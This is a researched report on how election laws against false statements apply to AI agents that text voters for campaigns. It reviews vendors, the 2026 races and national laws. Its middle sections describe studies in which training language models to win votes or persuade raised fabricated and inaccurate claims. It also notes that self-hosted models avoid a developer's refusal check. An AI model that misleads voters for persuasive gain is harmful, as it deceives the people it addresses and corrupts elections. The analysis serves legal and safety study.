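# How election law on false statements applies to AI campaign agents

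## AI campaign agents and the people behind them

Election laws in many countries forbid certain false statements made to influence a vote, such as a wrong polling date or, in some places, an invented scandal about a candidate. Legislators wrote most of these laws with human speakers in mind, who may or may not know that a claim is untrue and who speak for a campaign or only for themselves. Campaigns now leave some of this speech to AI campaign agents, which are AI systems that talk to voters on behalf of a candidate, party or political committee. These agents are usually language models, programs that produce text from patterns learned in training. If an agent sends a voter something false, it may be unclear whose statement it was and whether anyone knew it was false.

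The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Pa. congressional candidate became the first in the world to use...* (2023) described "Ashley", an AI that made thousands of calls to likely primary voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania. By the 2026 US midterm elections, several companies were selling agents that do the same work by text message.

### How an agent works

*A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, in Campaigns & Elections, describes how Convos, a startup formerly called PubSent, builds an agent from the candidate biographies, platforms, policy positions and event details its clients supply. A short text then goes out to a list of phone numbers. Javaid (2026) reported for NPR, in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, that Convos coaches clients to write one sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. If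 the voter replies, the model takes over. Convos's chief executive, Tom Carroll, told NPR that it answers within 30 seconds and in any language.

Accounts differ on who sends the first text. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told Javaid that a human writes and sends it in almost all cases, whereas Campaigns & Elections reports that Convos's agent sends the "starter texts". Both may be right if a person writes the message and software sends it. Either way, a staff member can check the opening text once before a million people receive it. Staff can't check the replies this way, because the model writes each one on the spot for a single reader.

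The software also gathers feedback from voters. MFStrategies, a marketing partner of the company, advertises in its newsletter *The Impact* that PubSent automatically tags every reply for sentiment, topic and level of support. Carroll told Deseret News that Convos gives campaigns detailed information on the most common questions and frustrations. Some candidates value this feedback as much as the outreach. Looking back on the Ashley calls in Tech Policy Press' *Forget Deepfakes*, Daniels said that such a tool in earlier races might have given her a very different platform.

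### Use in the 2026 midterms

The best-documented case is the spring 2026 race for a seat on the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Defend Our Courts, an outside group that supported the liberal candidate Chris Taylor, hired Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. One message offered answers about Taylor's record and said, "I'm a virtual assistant standing by to answer your questions". The group told Wisconsin Public Radio that more than 1.1 million people received texts and over 10,000 responded (*Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election*, 2026). Deseret News reported similar totals for a period of under three weeks, but counted "conversations" rather than responses. A voter who texts back "stop" has also responded, so the cautious reading is that about 1 percent of the people texted wrote back at all. Taylor won by such a wide margin that the result doesn't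 show whether the texts persuaded anyone.

Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, a firm that specialises in AI texting, told Javaid that Vector had sent 2.5 million texts in the season up to July and held "over 20,000 to 30,000 conversations". Santalucia said that between 5 and 10 percent of people respond, and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. If each text had gone to a different person, that response rate would mean 125,000 to 250,000 responses, far more than the conversations Vector counted. Vector may have texted the same people repeatedly, or it may count only the longer exchanges, which on its own percentages would number between 12,500 and 50,000.

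Convos said it had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and was roughly halfway to its target of 100 for 2026. All of these numbers come from companies that sell the service or, in Wisconsin, from the group that bought it, and both have reason to make it look popular. Javaid notes that it is hard to establish how many campaigns use AI to text voters. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, which is not a texting vendor, in which 59 percent of consultants said they used AI at least weekly. That figure covers every use of AI in their work, though, so it is weak evidence about agents.

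Some users have reservations about AI. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for the House in West Virginia and "personally pretty against AI", adopted an agent, which Parsi called probably the most complicated decision of the campaign, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Others in the trade refuse to use agents. Nathan Rifkin, who co-leads the progressive texting company Scale to Win, told Javaid that the risks outweigh the benefits, since the chatbot could, for example, give out false information or be goaded by a voter into saying something horrific in the candidate's voice. In an analysis for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, Bayar adds the risk that the chatbot will make promises the campaign may not endorse (*Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, 2026).

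### Three designs

How much a campaign can foresee of what its agent will tell voters depends on how the vendor built it.

The most restricted design sends only approved text. People write a stock of answers and the software picks one, so any falsehood in an answer was already there when someone approved it. Vendors describe their products in roughly these terms. Carroll told Wisconsin Public Radio that Convos relies solely on data from its client, unlike general chatbots that create new content. The notes to Carroll's interview on the podcast Digital Politics with Karen Jagoda, *Using AI-Powered Text Messaging Platform to Scale Interactive Voter Engagement* (2026), mention a "knowledge base" that keeps information accurate and controlled. But CBS News describes the agents of this election cycle as large language models that vendors load with campaign-approved material and instruct in how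 to engage voters. Even with approved material, such a model composes its own sentences, and it can get a detail wrong or fill a gap. A campaign that wants control over the wording needs something closer to the tool that TechBuzz News (2026) profiled, where a human reviews every message before it goes out, although this loses most of the speed.

In a second design, the model composes its own answers. The vendor tells it whom to support and perhaps what tone to take, and the model draws on what it learned in training. It can answer questions that nobody at the campaign anticipated, including questions about the opponent. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* tested models in much this role. Models that argued for a candidate shifted voters' preferences by more than video advertisements typically do, mostly by citing facts and evidence, though some of the claims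 they presented as facts were wrong.

The third design adds training for votes, which means adjusting a model to produce more of the messages that voters preferred. The agent tries different messages on different voters, and the vendor scores each exchange, for instance by whether the voter's stated support for the candidate went up. A training program then changes the model's numerical settings to make messages like the high-scoring ones more likely, and the cycle repeats. Using simulated voters instead of real ones can make the process cheaper. Because the ballot is secret, the vendor can't score messages by how people actually voted and has to use a substitute, such as a survey answer or a friendly reply. Unless somebody builds accuracy into the score, a true message and a false one that win equal support get the same score.

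It is uncertain whether any campaign does this. Javaid, Wisconsin Public Radio, Campaigns & Elections and Deseret News describe none that does, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because vendors told Javaid that clients are not keen on going public, partly to protect their "secret sauce". The trade's use of the word "train" makes it even harder to tell. Deseret News writes that Convos "trained" its product on Taylor's voting history and policy positions, meaning that the company supplied the agent with that material. Tars' sales page, *Election Campaign Voter Engagement Agent*, advertises a loop of "train, test, deploy, learn, improve" that aims to fix failed answers.

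In the closest documented practice to training AI agents to win votes, agents record what voters want, and people in the campaigns use those records to shape later messages. Replacing those people with an automatic training step would require little new technology, because every reply is already tagged with a level of support, which is the kind of score such training needs.

### The chain of parties

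Several organisations stand between the candidate and the voter's phone, and this report uses one term for each from here on. The campaign orders the outreach, and the vendor builds and runs the agent. The developer made the underlying model, the carrier transmits the messages, and the platform hosts posts or advertisements. Contracts vary, but this is the usual division of work.

| Party | Controls | Can see |
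|---|---|---|
| Campaign | The list of voters, the approved material, the budget | The vendor's summaries, and full transcripts if the contract provides them |
| Vendor | The agent's instructions, any further training, filters, the off switch | Every conversation |
| Developer | The underlying model and the terms of its use | Conversations that pass through its own servers; nothing if the vendor runs its own copy of the model |
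| Carrier | Which senders may use the network, and which messages it blocks | Sender, recipient and the text of ordinary SMS messages, but not how the agent came to write them |
| Platform | Its rules for posts and ads, and their removal | Whatever the agent posts there, and none of the text messages |

Real arrangements can involve more parties. In Wisconsin, someone other than the candidate's own campaign ordered the outreach, and a spokesperson for Taylor told Wisconsin Public Radio that the campaign could not control what outside groups did. Two companies may also share the vendor's role. In 2026, aKillion, which makes AI agents, and Subtext, which runs a texting service, launched a joint product for candidates. Subtext's listed features include audit logs and 10DLC registration, the scheme under which US carriers register organisations that send bulk texts from ordinary ten-digit numbers.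 In CMOtech US, the partners distinguish between the "infrastructure" and the "intelligence layer". With this division, one company may hold the record of what the agent sent while the other has the ability to change the agent.

The table does not include the opponent. An opponent can see a false television advertisement and answer it, but will learn of a false text sent in a private conversation only if the one voter who received it passes it on.

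### The running example

One invented case will serve to test each legal rule in turn. A candidate for the national legislature hires a vendor, and the vendor's agent, trained for votes, holds text conversations with 20,000 voters. That is the low end of what Vector Political reported for half a year. Nobody tells the agent to lie. The campaign has supplied accurate material and the vendor's instructions say nothing about deception. Among the messages that the agent nevertheless sends are these four, the test statements:

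- Statement A, a false claim about an opponent's vote: "She voted to cut veterans' health care." The official record shows that she voted against the cut.
- Statement B, a false claim that the opponent was investigated for fraud: "Prosecutors looked into her for fraud two years ago." No prosecutor did.
- Statement C, a false instruction on how to vote: "You can still vote on Wednesday if the lines are long." The polls close on Tuesday.
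- Statement D, a harsh opinion: "She is a disgrace to this district."

None of this requires malice, or even training to win votes. There is direct evidence for C from ordinary chatbots with no candidate to promote. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, asked several models about voting in the US elections. It judged that 12 percent of the answers to its general English prompts could meaningfully mislead a voter. One model, Muse Spark, twice gave Election Day as November 4, 2026, a day late. A and B could happen when a voter asks a leading question and the model supplies the detail that would make the answer yes.

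Scale also matters. If statement B appears in only one conversation in a hundred, 200 voters receive it, possibly in 200 different wordings. A campaign worker who reads fifty random transcripts would then have about a 60 percent chance of missing it.

### Some legal vocabulary

A crime is an offence that the state prosecutes and a court can punish with a fine or prison. The prosecutor usually has to prove it beyond reasonable doubt and, for most serious offences, must also prove that the accused had a particular state of mind. False voting instructions can lead to a conviction. Tech Policy Press' *What You Need to Know About Generative AI's Emerging Role in Political Campaigns* describes two men sentenced for robocalls that spread false information about voting by mail in Ohio.

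In a civil claim, one party sues another, typically for money. In the United States, the party suing generally has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not. That party may be the person the statement harmed, as in defamation, which is damaging someone's reputation with a falsehood. It may also be a public authority seeking a civil penalty, which resembles a fine but carries no criminal conviction. Legislatures differ on whether to use criminal or civil penalties for similar conduct. A memo for the Montana Legislature lists 2024 state laws that require disclaimers on AI-made campaign material. New Mexico enforces its law with criminal penalties, while Oregon uses civil ones.

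An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a party that disobeys it can be punished for contempt of court. Injunctions matter in elections because other remedies tend to come after the vote. In the example, a judge might order the vendor to stop its agent from repeating statement B, and the vendor would then have to find a way to keep the language model from making that statement in any wording.

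All of these remedies usually depend on whether a statement is one of fact or opinion. A false statement of fact is one that evidence can disprove. The legislature's voting record disproves A, and the official election calendar disproves C. B is also a claim of fact, but it is harder to disprove because the opponent has to show that something never happened. No document could prove or disprove D. Putting "in my opinion" in front of a claim does not by itself make it an opinion, because "in my opinion she took bribes" still implies that she took them. An agent that composes its own replies can move from opinion to a claim of fact within a single exchange. It might call the opponent a disgrace and, when the voter asks why, answer with statement B.

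## What training for votes does to accuracy

In the running example, nobody tells the agent to lie. All language models make some factual errors, but if training for votes adds to them, some of the false statements result from the vendor's decision to train the agent that way. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this most directly. The two Stanford researchers trained language models to win simulated elections and compared the campaign messages the models wrote before and after training.

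### A simulated election

El and Zou used 1,024 biographies of congressional candidates for training and another 1,024 for testing. For each biography, a model wrote two one-paragraph campaign speeches, reasoning in private before each one. Its instructions were to "stay faithful to the biography while making it as compelling as possible".

Twenty simulated voters then each read both speeches, commented on them and chose one. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, played every voter, with a different character description for each. Both speeches described the same candidate, so only differences in the writing could affect the result.

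One training method, rejection fine-tuning, keeps the speech that most of the voters chose, together with the reasoning that led to it, and discards the other. It then adjusts the model to make the kept text more likely, by minimising this quantity, called the loss:

L(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m | a)]

Here *a* is a biography and *m* is the winning speech with its reasoning. π_θ(m | a) is the probability that a model with numerical settings θ writes *m* when given *a*, and E is an average over the training biographies. Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the winning speeches become more probable. The formula does not measure truth, so an invented figure affects training only if it wins or loses votes.

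Even a slight preference among voters for speeches with invented figures is enough to make a model invent them more often. Suppose that 5 percent of a model's speeches contain an invented figure, and that these speeches beat speeches without one 60 percent of the time. About 6 percent of the winning speeches will then contain an invented figure, so a model that learns to imitate the winners will invent figures slightly more often than before.

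The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each of the 20 voters wrote about the two speeches. Their comments may show which part of a speech appealed to them, not just which speech won.

El and Zou applied both methods to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, two small models that anyone can download. Each training run took one or two hours on a single graphics processor, which any vendor could afford. When they tried to train an OpenAI model through OpenAI's service, its system rejected the election job as unsafe. A vendor that runs its own copy of a downloaded model does not have to pass that check.

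### Results for the two models

El and Zou tested each trained model head-to-head against its untrained version on the 1,024 test candidates. The excess win rate is how far the trained model's win rate exceeded 50%, in percentage points. They used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to judge what the messages contained.

| Model and method | Excess win rate | Messages flagged as disinformation | Messages with populist language |
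|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.41 | 5.70% before, 6.97% after | 26.69% before, 30.01% after |
| Qwen, text feedback | 3.04 | 5.70% before, 7.23% after | 26.69% before, 29.87% after |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 4.16 | 5.08% before, 6.41% after | 23.02% before, 24.45% after |
| Llama, text feedback | 4.87 | 5.08% before, 6.41% after | 23.02% before, 24.97% after |

According to the paper's summary, a 4.9 percent gain in vote share "coincides with 22.3% more disinformation", but the two numbers come from different models. Llama with text feedback gained the 4.9 points, while the 22.3 percent is from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. Llama's disinformation rose by even more, 26.2 percent, so the mismatch doesn't exaggerate the problem. But both percentages are relative to a low starting rate. The share of messages flagged as disinformation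 rose by 1.3 percentage points for Llama and by 1.3 to 1.5 for Qwen.

These differences are small. Of 1,024 test messages, 5.08 percent is 52 and 6.41 percent is about 66. If the two sets were independent samples, a gap of 14 or more messages would arise by chance about one time in five even if training had no effect. On the third of its three passes, the judge flagged fewer messages from Llama with text feedback (5.47 percent) than from the untrained model (5.66 percent). All four averages rose, which is some evidence of an effect, but the comparisons aren't fully independent because each pair shares a baseline.

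The result also depends on who the voters are. In the main experiment, they were film characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with voters defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Training then won more votes than before, with excess win rates of 4.0 to 7.1 points, but the average change in disinformation was zero. Populist language increased with both audiences. Training therefore changed rhetoric more consistently than it changed disinformation, and such rhetoric is closer to statement D, the harsh opinion, than to A, B or C.

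### What the judge counted as false

El and Zou tested the election messages for disinformation by asking GPT-4o whether each one contained numbers or other quantitative claims that were not in the candidate's biography. This identifies unsupported figures, which may or may not be false. The test would flag a correct margin of victory that a model recalled from its original training, and it would miss an invented scandal that included no numbers.

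Of the four test statements, the judge would probably flag only B, the false claim about a fraud investigation, and only because it contains the words "two years ago". It would miss A, the false claim about a vote, and C, the false voting instruction. El and Zou compared the judge's answers with human labels on 20 election messages, and the two matched on 18, but that confirms only that the judge can spot unsupported numbers. The speeches also promoted a candidate from that candidate's own biography rather than answering questions about an opponent, where A and B would come up.

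El and Zou tested their method on real people only for sales. Participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, close to what the simulated customers had predicted. Nobody has shown that the election speeches would do as well with real voters, and no independent team appears to have repeated the experiment.

### The arithmetic for 20,000 messages

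Suppose the agent in the running example sends one substantial message to each of its 20,000 voters, with Llama's error rates, and suppose every flagged message is false. Without training for votes, 5.08 percent of the messages, or 1,016, would be false. Training would raise that to 6.41 percent, or 1,282, an increase of 266 false messages.

The untrained model accounts for almost four fifths of the total. A campaign that used this model without training it for votes would avoid the 266 but still send the other 1,016. The law on fault determines whether sending messages with a known error rate is reckless.

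The figure of 266 also depends on the model, the training method and how the voters are defined. The same calculation gives 306 additional flagged messages for Qwen with text feedback, but only about 20 for Llama with the voters defined by demographics. For Qwen with rejection fine-tuning and those same voters, the number of flagged messages falls by roughly 160. A vendor could not know in advance which case applied to its own agent, so it would have to check the agent's messages before and after training.

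### Experiments with real people

In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* each published experiments in which people talked politics with chatbots. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the *Science* paper, is more useful for understanding the effects of training because it compared several ways of making a model persuasive and measured how accurate the model's statements were with each.

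UK adults held text conversations with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A model with web search then scored the accuracy of 466,769 claims from more than 91,000 conversations. Its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81 percent of the claims accurate.

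This table gives the effect of four changes, in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing each reply with a model that predicts persuasion (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Using OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of its August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.53 |
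| Telling a Llama model to use fabricated information | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

For the result in the first row, the researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made the chatbot more persuasive and slightly less accurate, as El and Zou's results would suggest.

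Training on messages that worked doesn't always reduce accuracy. In the study in the second row, researchers trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This method is close to rejection fine-tuning, which also trains on winning examples, but it made the models more accurate and no more persuasive. The source of the examples may explain the difference. El and Zou's models learned from their own speeches, including the errors, while the earlier conversations came from a range of models, some much stronger than the models being trained.

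The largest loss of accuracy came from OpenAI's update to GPT-4o. OpenAI has not published how the training of the two versions differed. If a vendor had switched its agent to the newer version, without doing any training itself, the agent would have lost far more accuracy than selecting for persuasion removed in Hackenburg and colleagues' study.

### Why persuasive models make more errors

The most persuasive models in the Science study made the most factual claims. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised persuasion to 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told simply to be persuasive. But accuracy fell when models were told to use facts. The newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate 62 percent of the time with that instruction, compared with 78 percent with other instructions.

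The false claims appear to be a by-product of making many claims and to add no persuasive force of their own. The model in the last row of the table, which was told to fabricate, became less accurate but no more convincing. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A campaign could in principle filter out the false claims and keep most of the effect, but a filter costs money and slows the agent down.

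The combination of methods that the researchers estimated to be most persuasive had an effect of 15.9 points. Models in these conditions made 22.1 claims per conversation, and 29.7 percent of those claims were inaccurate. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average condition. Over 20,000 conversations, there would be about 131,000 inaccurate claims instead of 18,000. These totals are far higher than El and Zou's because they include every inaccurate claim in a long exchange, while El and Zou's include only unsupported numbers in a single paragraph.

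The Nature study *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* looked at candidates instead of issues. Before the 2024 US presidential election, chatbots argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. A conversation of about six minutes moved preferences by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, according to Petrova (2025) in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. The study also tested chatbots supporting Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada, and Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in Poland. When the researchers barred the chatbots from using factual claims, much of the persuasive effect disappeared, as Argyle reports in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary in Science.

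Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that models supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia (2025), Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai note that this happened "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". El and Zou also instructed their models to stay faithful to the biography. Telling an agent to be accurate is therefore a weak safeguard, although it may still matter as evidence of what the campaign intended.

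Rand also told AIhub that arguments that use only accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". An accuracy score would not catch an agent that told voters about one unpopular vote and left out the ten votes that followed.

### Whether voters would catch the errors

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Accurate and inaccurate claims were also about equally associated with persuasion. These later findings cast doubt on El and Zou's suggestion that training on real voters might do less harm than training on simulated ones because real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented claims.

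An agent that learns from such people gets almost no signal when it says something false. Only someone who checks its claims against the record can correct it.

The effect on accuracy also depends heavily on what the vendor counts as success. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The methods that changed opinions most were not those that produced the most signatures. Packing a conversation with information, one of the best ways to change opinions, was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Training an agent to win donations or sign-ups might therefore do less damage to accuracy than training it to change minds.

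### How much AI can move an election

The effects in these experiments may not carry over to an election, though some of the alarm about them assumes they will. The participants had agreed to take part, usually for pay, and spent several minutes in conversation. In the Nature study, they also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. In Wisconsin, by contrast, only about 1 percent of the people who received a text replied. A campaign agent also takes a side openly, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that a model persuades less when people see it as biased.

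Field experiments, which measure what happens in real campaigns, tend to find smaller effects. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds* describes one in which ordinary campaign texts raised turnout in the 2018 US midterms by 0.25 percentage points. Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust* reports that messages meant to increase conservatives' trust in elections mostly failed in a 2024 field experiment in Texas, although similar messages had worked well in surveys. No comparable field experiment on AI texting agents appears to exist.

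There is also little evidence so far that tailoring arguments to each person helps AI win votes. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In the Science study, using participants' personal information never added more than one point.

Other doubts about AI's persuasiveness have held up less well. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than skilled people, beating elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. The petition study shows that chatbots can change what people do as well as what they say in surveys, at least for actions that take little effort. AI may also be cheaper. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports an estimate of $48 to $75 to persuade one voter,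 against $100 by traditional methods, though traditional methods still reach more people.

Two of the 2026 findings suggest that AI would have a more modest effect by text message. AI lost its advantage over the debaters when the researchers held it to about 50 words per message and a human typing speed, and long replies are impractical in a text conversation. AI's average effect also faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 over the next five to ten months, which matters less to a campaign that texts people in the last week before an election than to one that starts in the spring.

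The opening message, which a person can check in advance, might affect more votes than anything the model writes afterwards, because it reaches more people. By a rough calculation, the agent in Wisconsin would have won about 400 votes if each of the 10,000 people who responded had a full conversation and a four-point shift meant four votes per hundred conversations. Both assumptions are generous. If the 1.1 million texts raised turnout as much as ordinary texts did in 2018, they would have brought out about 2,750 more voters, though not all of them would have supported Taylor.

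The sceptics are therefore more convincing about total effect, at least while so few people reply. Their argument is weaker for a very close race, where 400 votes can decide the result, and it hardly applies to false voting instructions. Statement C can keep people from voting without changing their political opinions, because a voter who believes it and arrives on Wednesday is too late to vote.

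## Which false statements election laws forbid

Election laws usually ban only certain kinds of falsehood and leave voters to judge the rest. Some laws cover false statements about a candidate, others misleading political advertising on any subject, and others only false instructions on how to vote. They also differ in their fault standard, which is what the accused must have known or disregarded. Both differences matter when an AI agent makes false statements that nobody planned.

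### False statements about a candidate

Under section 106 of the UK's *Representation of the People Act 1983*, a person commits an "illegal practice" if, before or during an election and in order to affect the result, they make or publish a "false statement of fact in relation to the candidate's personal character or conduct". They have a defence if they can show that they believed the statement and had reasonable grounds for believing it. Nobody has to prove that the speaker lied, and a careless mistake is enough to break the law.

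A criminal court can fine someone for making a forbidden false statement. *The law, the election and thumping voters* (Press Gazette, 2001) reports that a journalist was fined £250 in 1998 for falsely claiming online that a candidate was gay. Separately, a losing candidate can petition an election court, where two judges decide whether the winner committed an illegal practice. If so, the winner loses the seat.

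The candidate can also ask for an injunction during the campaign. Under section 106, initial evidence that the statement is false is enough for a temporary injunction. In a defamation case, however, English courts will not grant one against a publisher who intends to argue that the statement is true, according to Local Government Lawyer.

### The Woolas case

The leading case on section 106 began with the general election of May 2010. Phil Woolas, a Labour minister, kept the seat of Oldham East and Saddleworth by 103 votes. The Liberal Democrat candidate, Elwyn Watkins, brought a petition over five statements in three Labour leaflets. Members of Woolas's team had drafted them, and Woolas had suggested changes and approved the final versions, according to Law Gazette's *Election rules*. The election court dismissed the complaint about two of the statements and upheld it for three:

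- The leaflet "Choose" claimed that Watkins had gone back on a promise to live in the constituency.
- "The Examiner", which looked like a newspaper, claimed that Watkins had tried to win the votes of Muslims who advocated violence, in particular against Woolas.
- "Labour Rose" claimed that Watkins had refused to condemn extremists who advocated violence against Woolas.

The court found that Woolas had not believed the claims about extremists. The claim about the broken promise was merely careless, because the team had no reasonable grounds for it. In November 2010 the court declared the election void, and its ruling barred Woolas from the House of Commons for three years.

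Woolas asked the High Court to review the decision, arguing that the statements concerned Watkins's politics, not his personal character. The election court had held that a statement could concern both. In *Woolas v The Parliamentary Election Court* (2010), the High Court disagreed and held that a court must classify a statement as one or the other. Statements about a candidate's family, religion, sexual conduct, business or finances are generally personal. A statement about a candidate's political position stays political even if it implies that the candidate is a hypocrite.

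The judges traced this distinction to the original law of 1895. In their view, Parliament had trusted voters to discount unfounded attacks on a candidate's politics, but thought they could not tell whether a damaging claim about someone's private character was true. The judges also worried about the low fault standard, because they thought ordinary debate could hardly go on if careless falsehoods about politics were crimes.

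The claim about a broken promise was political under this test, so the High Court reversed that finding. The other two statements were personal because they portrayed Watkins as condoning violence, so the election stayed void. Labour held the seat with a new candidate in January 2011. But the legal blog Head of Legal concluded that merely claiming an opponent had courted extremists would generally be lawful, even if the speaker knew it was false.

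The ruling nearly settles how section 106 treats statement A, the false claim about an opponent's vote. In a 1901 case, the claim that an MP had voted against money and supplies for the Boer War counted as political. Ten years later, an Irish judge suggested that a leaflet falsely accusing a candidate of voting against old-age pensions might harm the candidate's "veracity and honour" more than their political character. The High Court declined to build on that suggestion. So the agent could make false claims about how the opponent voted without breaking section 106, and so could a person who did it deliberately.

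Statement B, the false claim about a fraud investigation, is different. The High Court used an accusation of corruption as a clear example of a personal statement, even when the corruption involves public office. B mentions only an investigation, but many readers would take it to mean there were grounds to suspect fraud.

The law can cover a personal statement that is not damaging in the usual sense. One judge said in 1896 that it would cover a claim that a candidate who supported temperance had drunk a glass of sherry. An agent that adds harmless but invented details about an opponent's life to an answer could therefore cause trouble for the campaign, although the High Court left room to exclude statements with only an insubstantial link to personal character.

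Section 106 may also cover false statements an agent makes about its own candidate. In a 2015 case about the MP Alistair Carmichael, a Scottish election court accepted that candidates can break section 106 by making false statements about themselves, although the petition failed on its facts. Training an agent on promotional speeches, as in El and Zou's experiment, is more likely to produce false statements about its own candidate than about opponents.

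Successful petitions are rare. When the High Court ruled on Woolas, there had been only seven since 1918, and the last substantial case on the meaning of "personal character or conduct" was from 1911. In 2015 an election court removed Lutfur Rahman, the mayor of Tower Hamlets in London, partly under section 106 but also for several other kinds of electoral misconduct.

### India, Canada and South Korea

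Section 123(4) of India's Representation of the People Act 1951 borrows the British phrase "personal character or conduct" but makes a violation harder to prove. The speaker must have believed the statement to be false or not believed it to be true, so an honest but careless mistake is no violation. The section covers candidates, their agents and anyone who publishes with the consent of the candidate or the election agent. Indian courts have sometimes treated apparent insults as statements of fact. In *Kumara Nand v Brijmohan Lal Sharma*, the Supreme Court held in the 1960s that a poem calling a candidate the greatest of thieves made a statement of fact. Statement D, which calls the opponent a disgrace, is less specific.

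Section 91 of the Canada Elections Act lists the false statements it forbids. They include false claims that a candidate, party leader or other public figure associated with a party has committed an offence, has been charged with one or is under investigation for one. The list also covers false statements about such a person's citizenship, place of birth, education, professional qualifications or membership in a group. Since 2021, when Parliament rewrote the section after the government lost a court case, the speaker must know that the statement is false.

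Statement B seems to be the kind of claim the Canadian list is meant to cover, but its tense may put it outside the wording. The list covers false claims that a candidate is under investigation, while B claims that prosecutors looked into the opponent two years ago. A court might read the section broadly enough to include B, or it might hold that a criminal offence covers only what its words state. An agent that rephrases the claim for each voter could produce both the past-tense and present-tense versions.

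South Korea's law is the broadest of the four. Article 250 of the Public Official Election Act punishes false statements that promote a candidate, including statements about the candidate's career, property and actions. It punishes false statements against a candidate more severely, and these don't have to be about personal matters, so the law would cover statement A.

South Korean prosecutors enforce this law even against prominent politicians. In November 2024 a court convicted Lee Jae-myung, then the opposition leader, for statements he made during the 2022 presidential campaign. An appeal court acquitted Lee in March 2025, and the Supreme Court overturned the acquittal in May. Lee won the presidency in June, and the courts suspended the case.

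| Law | What the speaker must have known | Who decides | Main sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 106 | Nothing, but the speaker can escape by showing an honest belief based on reasonable grounds | Election court or criminal court | Loss of the seat and a three-year bar; a fine |
| India, section 123(4) | That the statement was false, or at least the speaker did not believe it to be true | High Court of the state | Loss of the seat; disqualification for up to six years |
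| Canada, section 91 | That the statement was false | Criminal court | Up to five years in prison and a fine of up to C$50,000 |
| South Korea, Article 250 | That the statement was false, or might be and the speaker accepted the risk | Criminal court | Up to seven years in prison; loss of office after a fine of one million won or more |

### Misleading political advertising

A law on election advertising can cover claims about taxes, hospitals or a party's record, as well as claims about people. The longest-running example is section 113 of South Australia's Electoral Act, which dates from 1985. It applies to electoral advertisements containing a statement presented as fact that is "inaccurate and misleading to a material extent". The state's electoral commission, ECSA, says in *Chapter 6* of its report on the 2022 election that an advertisement must be both inaccurate and misleading to break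 the law. The section does not cover opinions or predictions.

Section 113 can apply even if a person didn't know the statement was false. People have a defence if they took no part in deciding the advertisement's content and could not reasonably have known that the statement was false. A campaign might try to use this defence for an advertisement written by an AI agent, but it would have to argue that giving the agent material and instructions did not count as taking part in deciding the content.

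The electoral commissioner assesses complaints on the balance of probabilities and can ask the advertiser to withdraw the claim or publish a retraction. If the advertiser refuses, the commissioner can go to the state's Supreme Court. ECSA lists maximum fines of A$5,000 for individuals and A$25,000 for companies. A court can impose these fines only after a conviction, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

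In 2022 ECSA dealt with 117 allegations of misleading advertising. It found no breach in 83 of them and too little evidence to assess another 10. In the remaining 24, about one in five of the total, it requested a retraction 9 times, asked for publication to stop 11 times, requested other remedies twice and gave 2 warnings. It referred nobody for prosecution.

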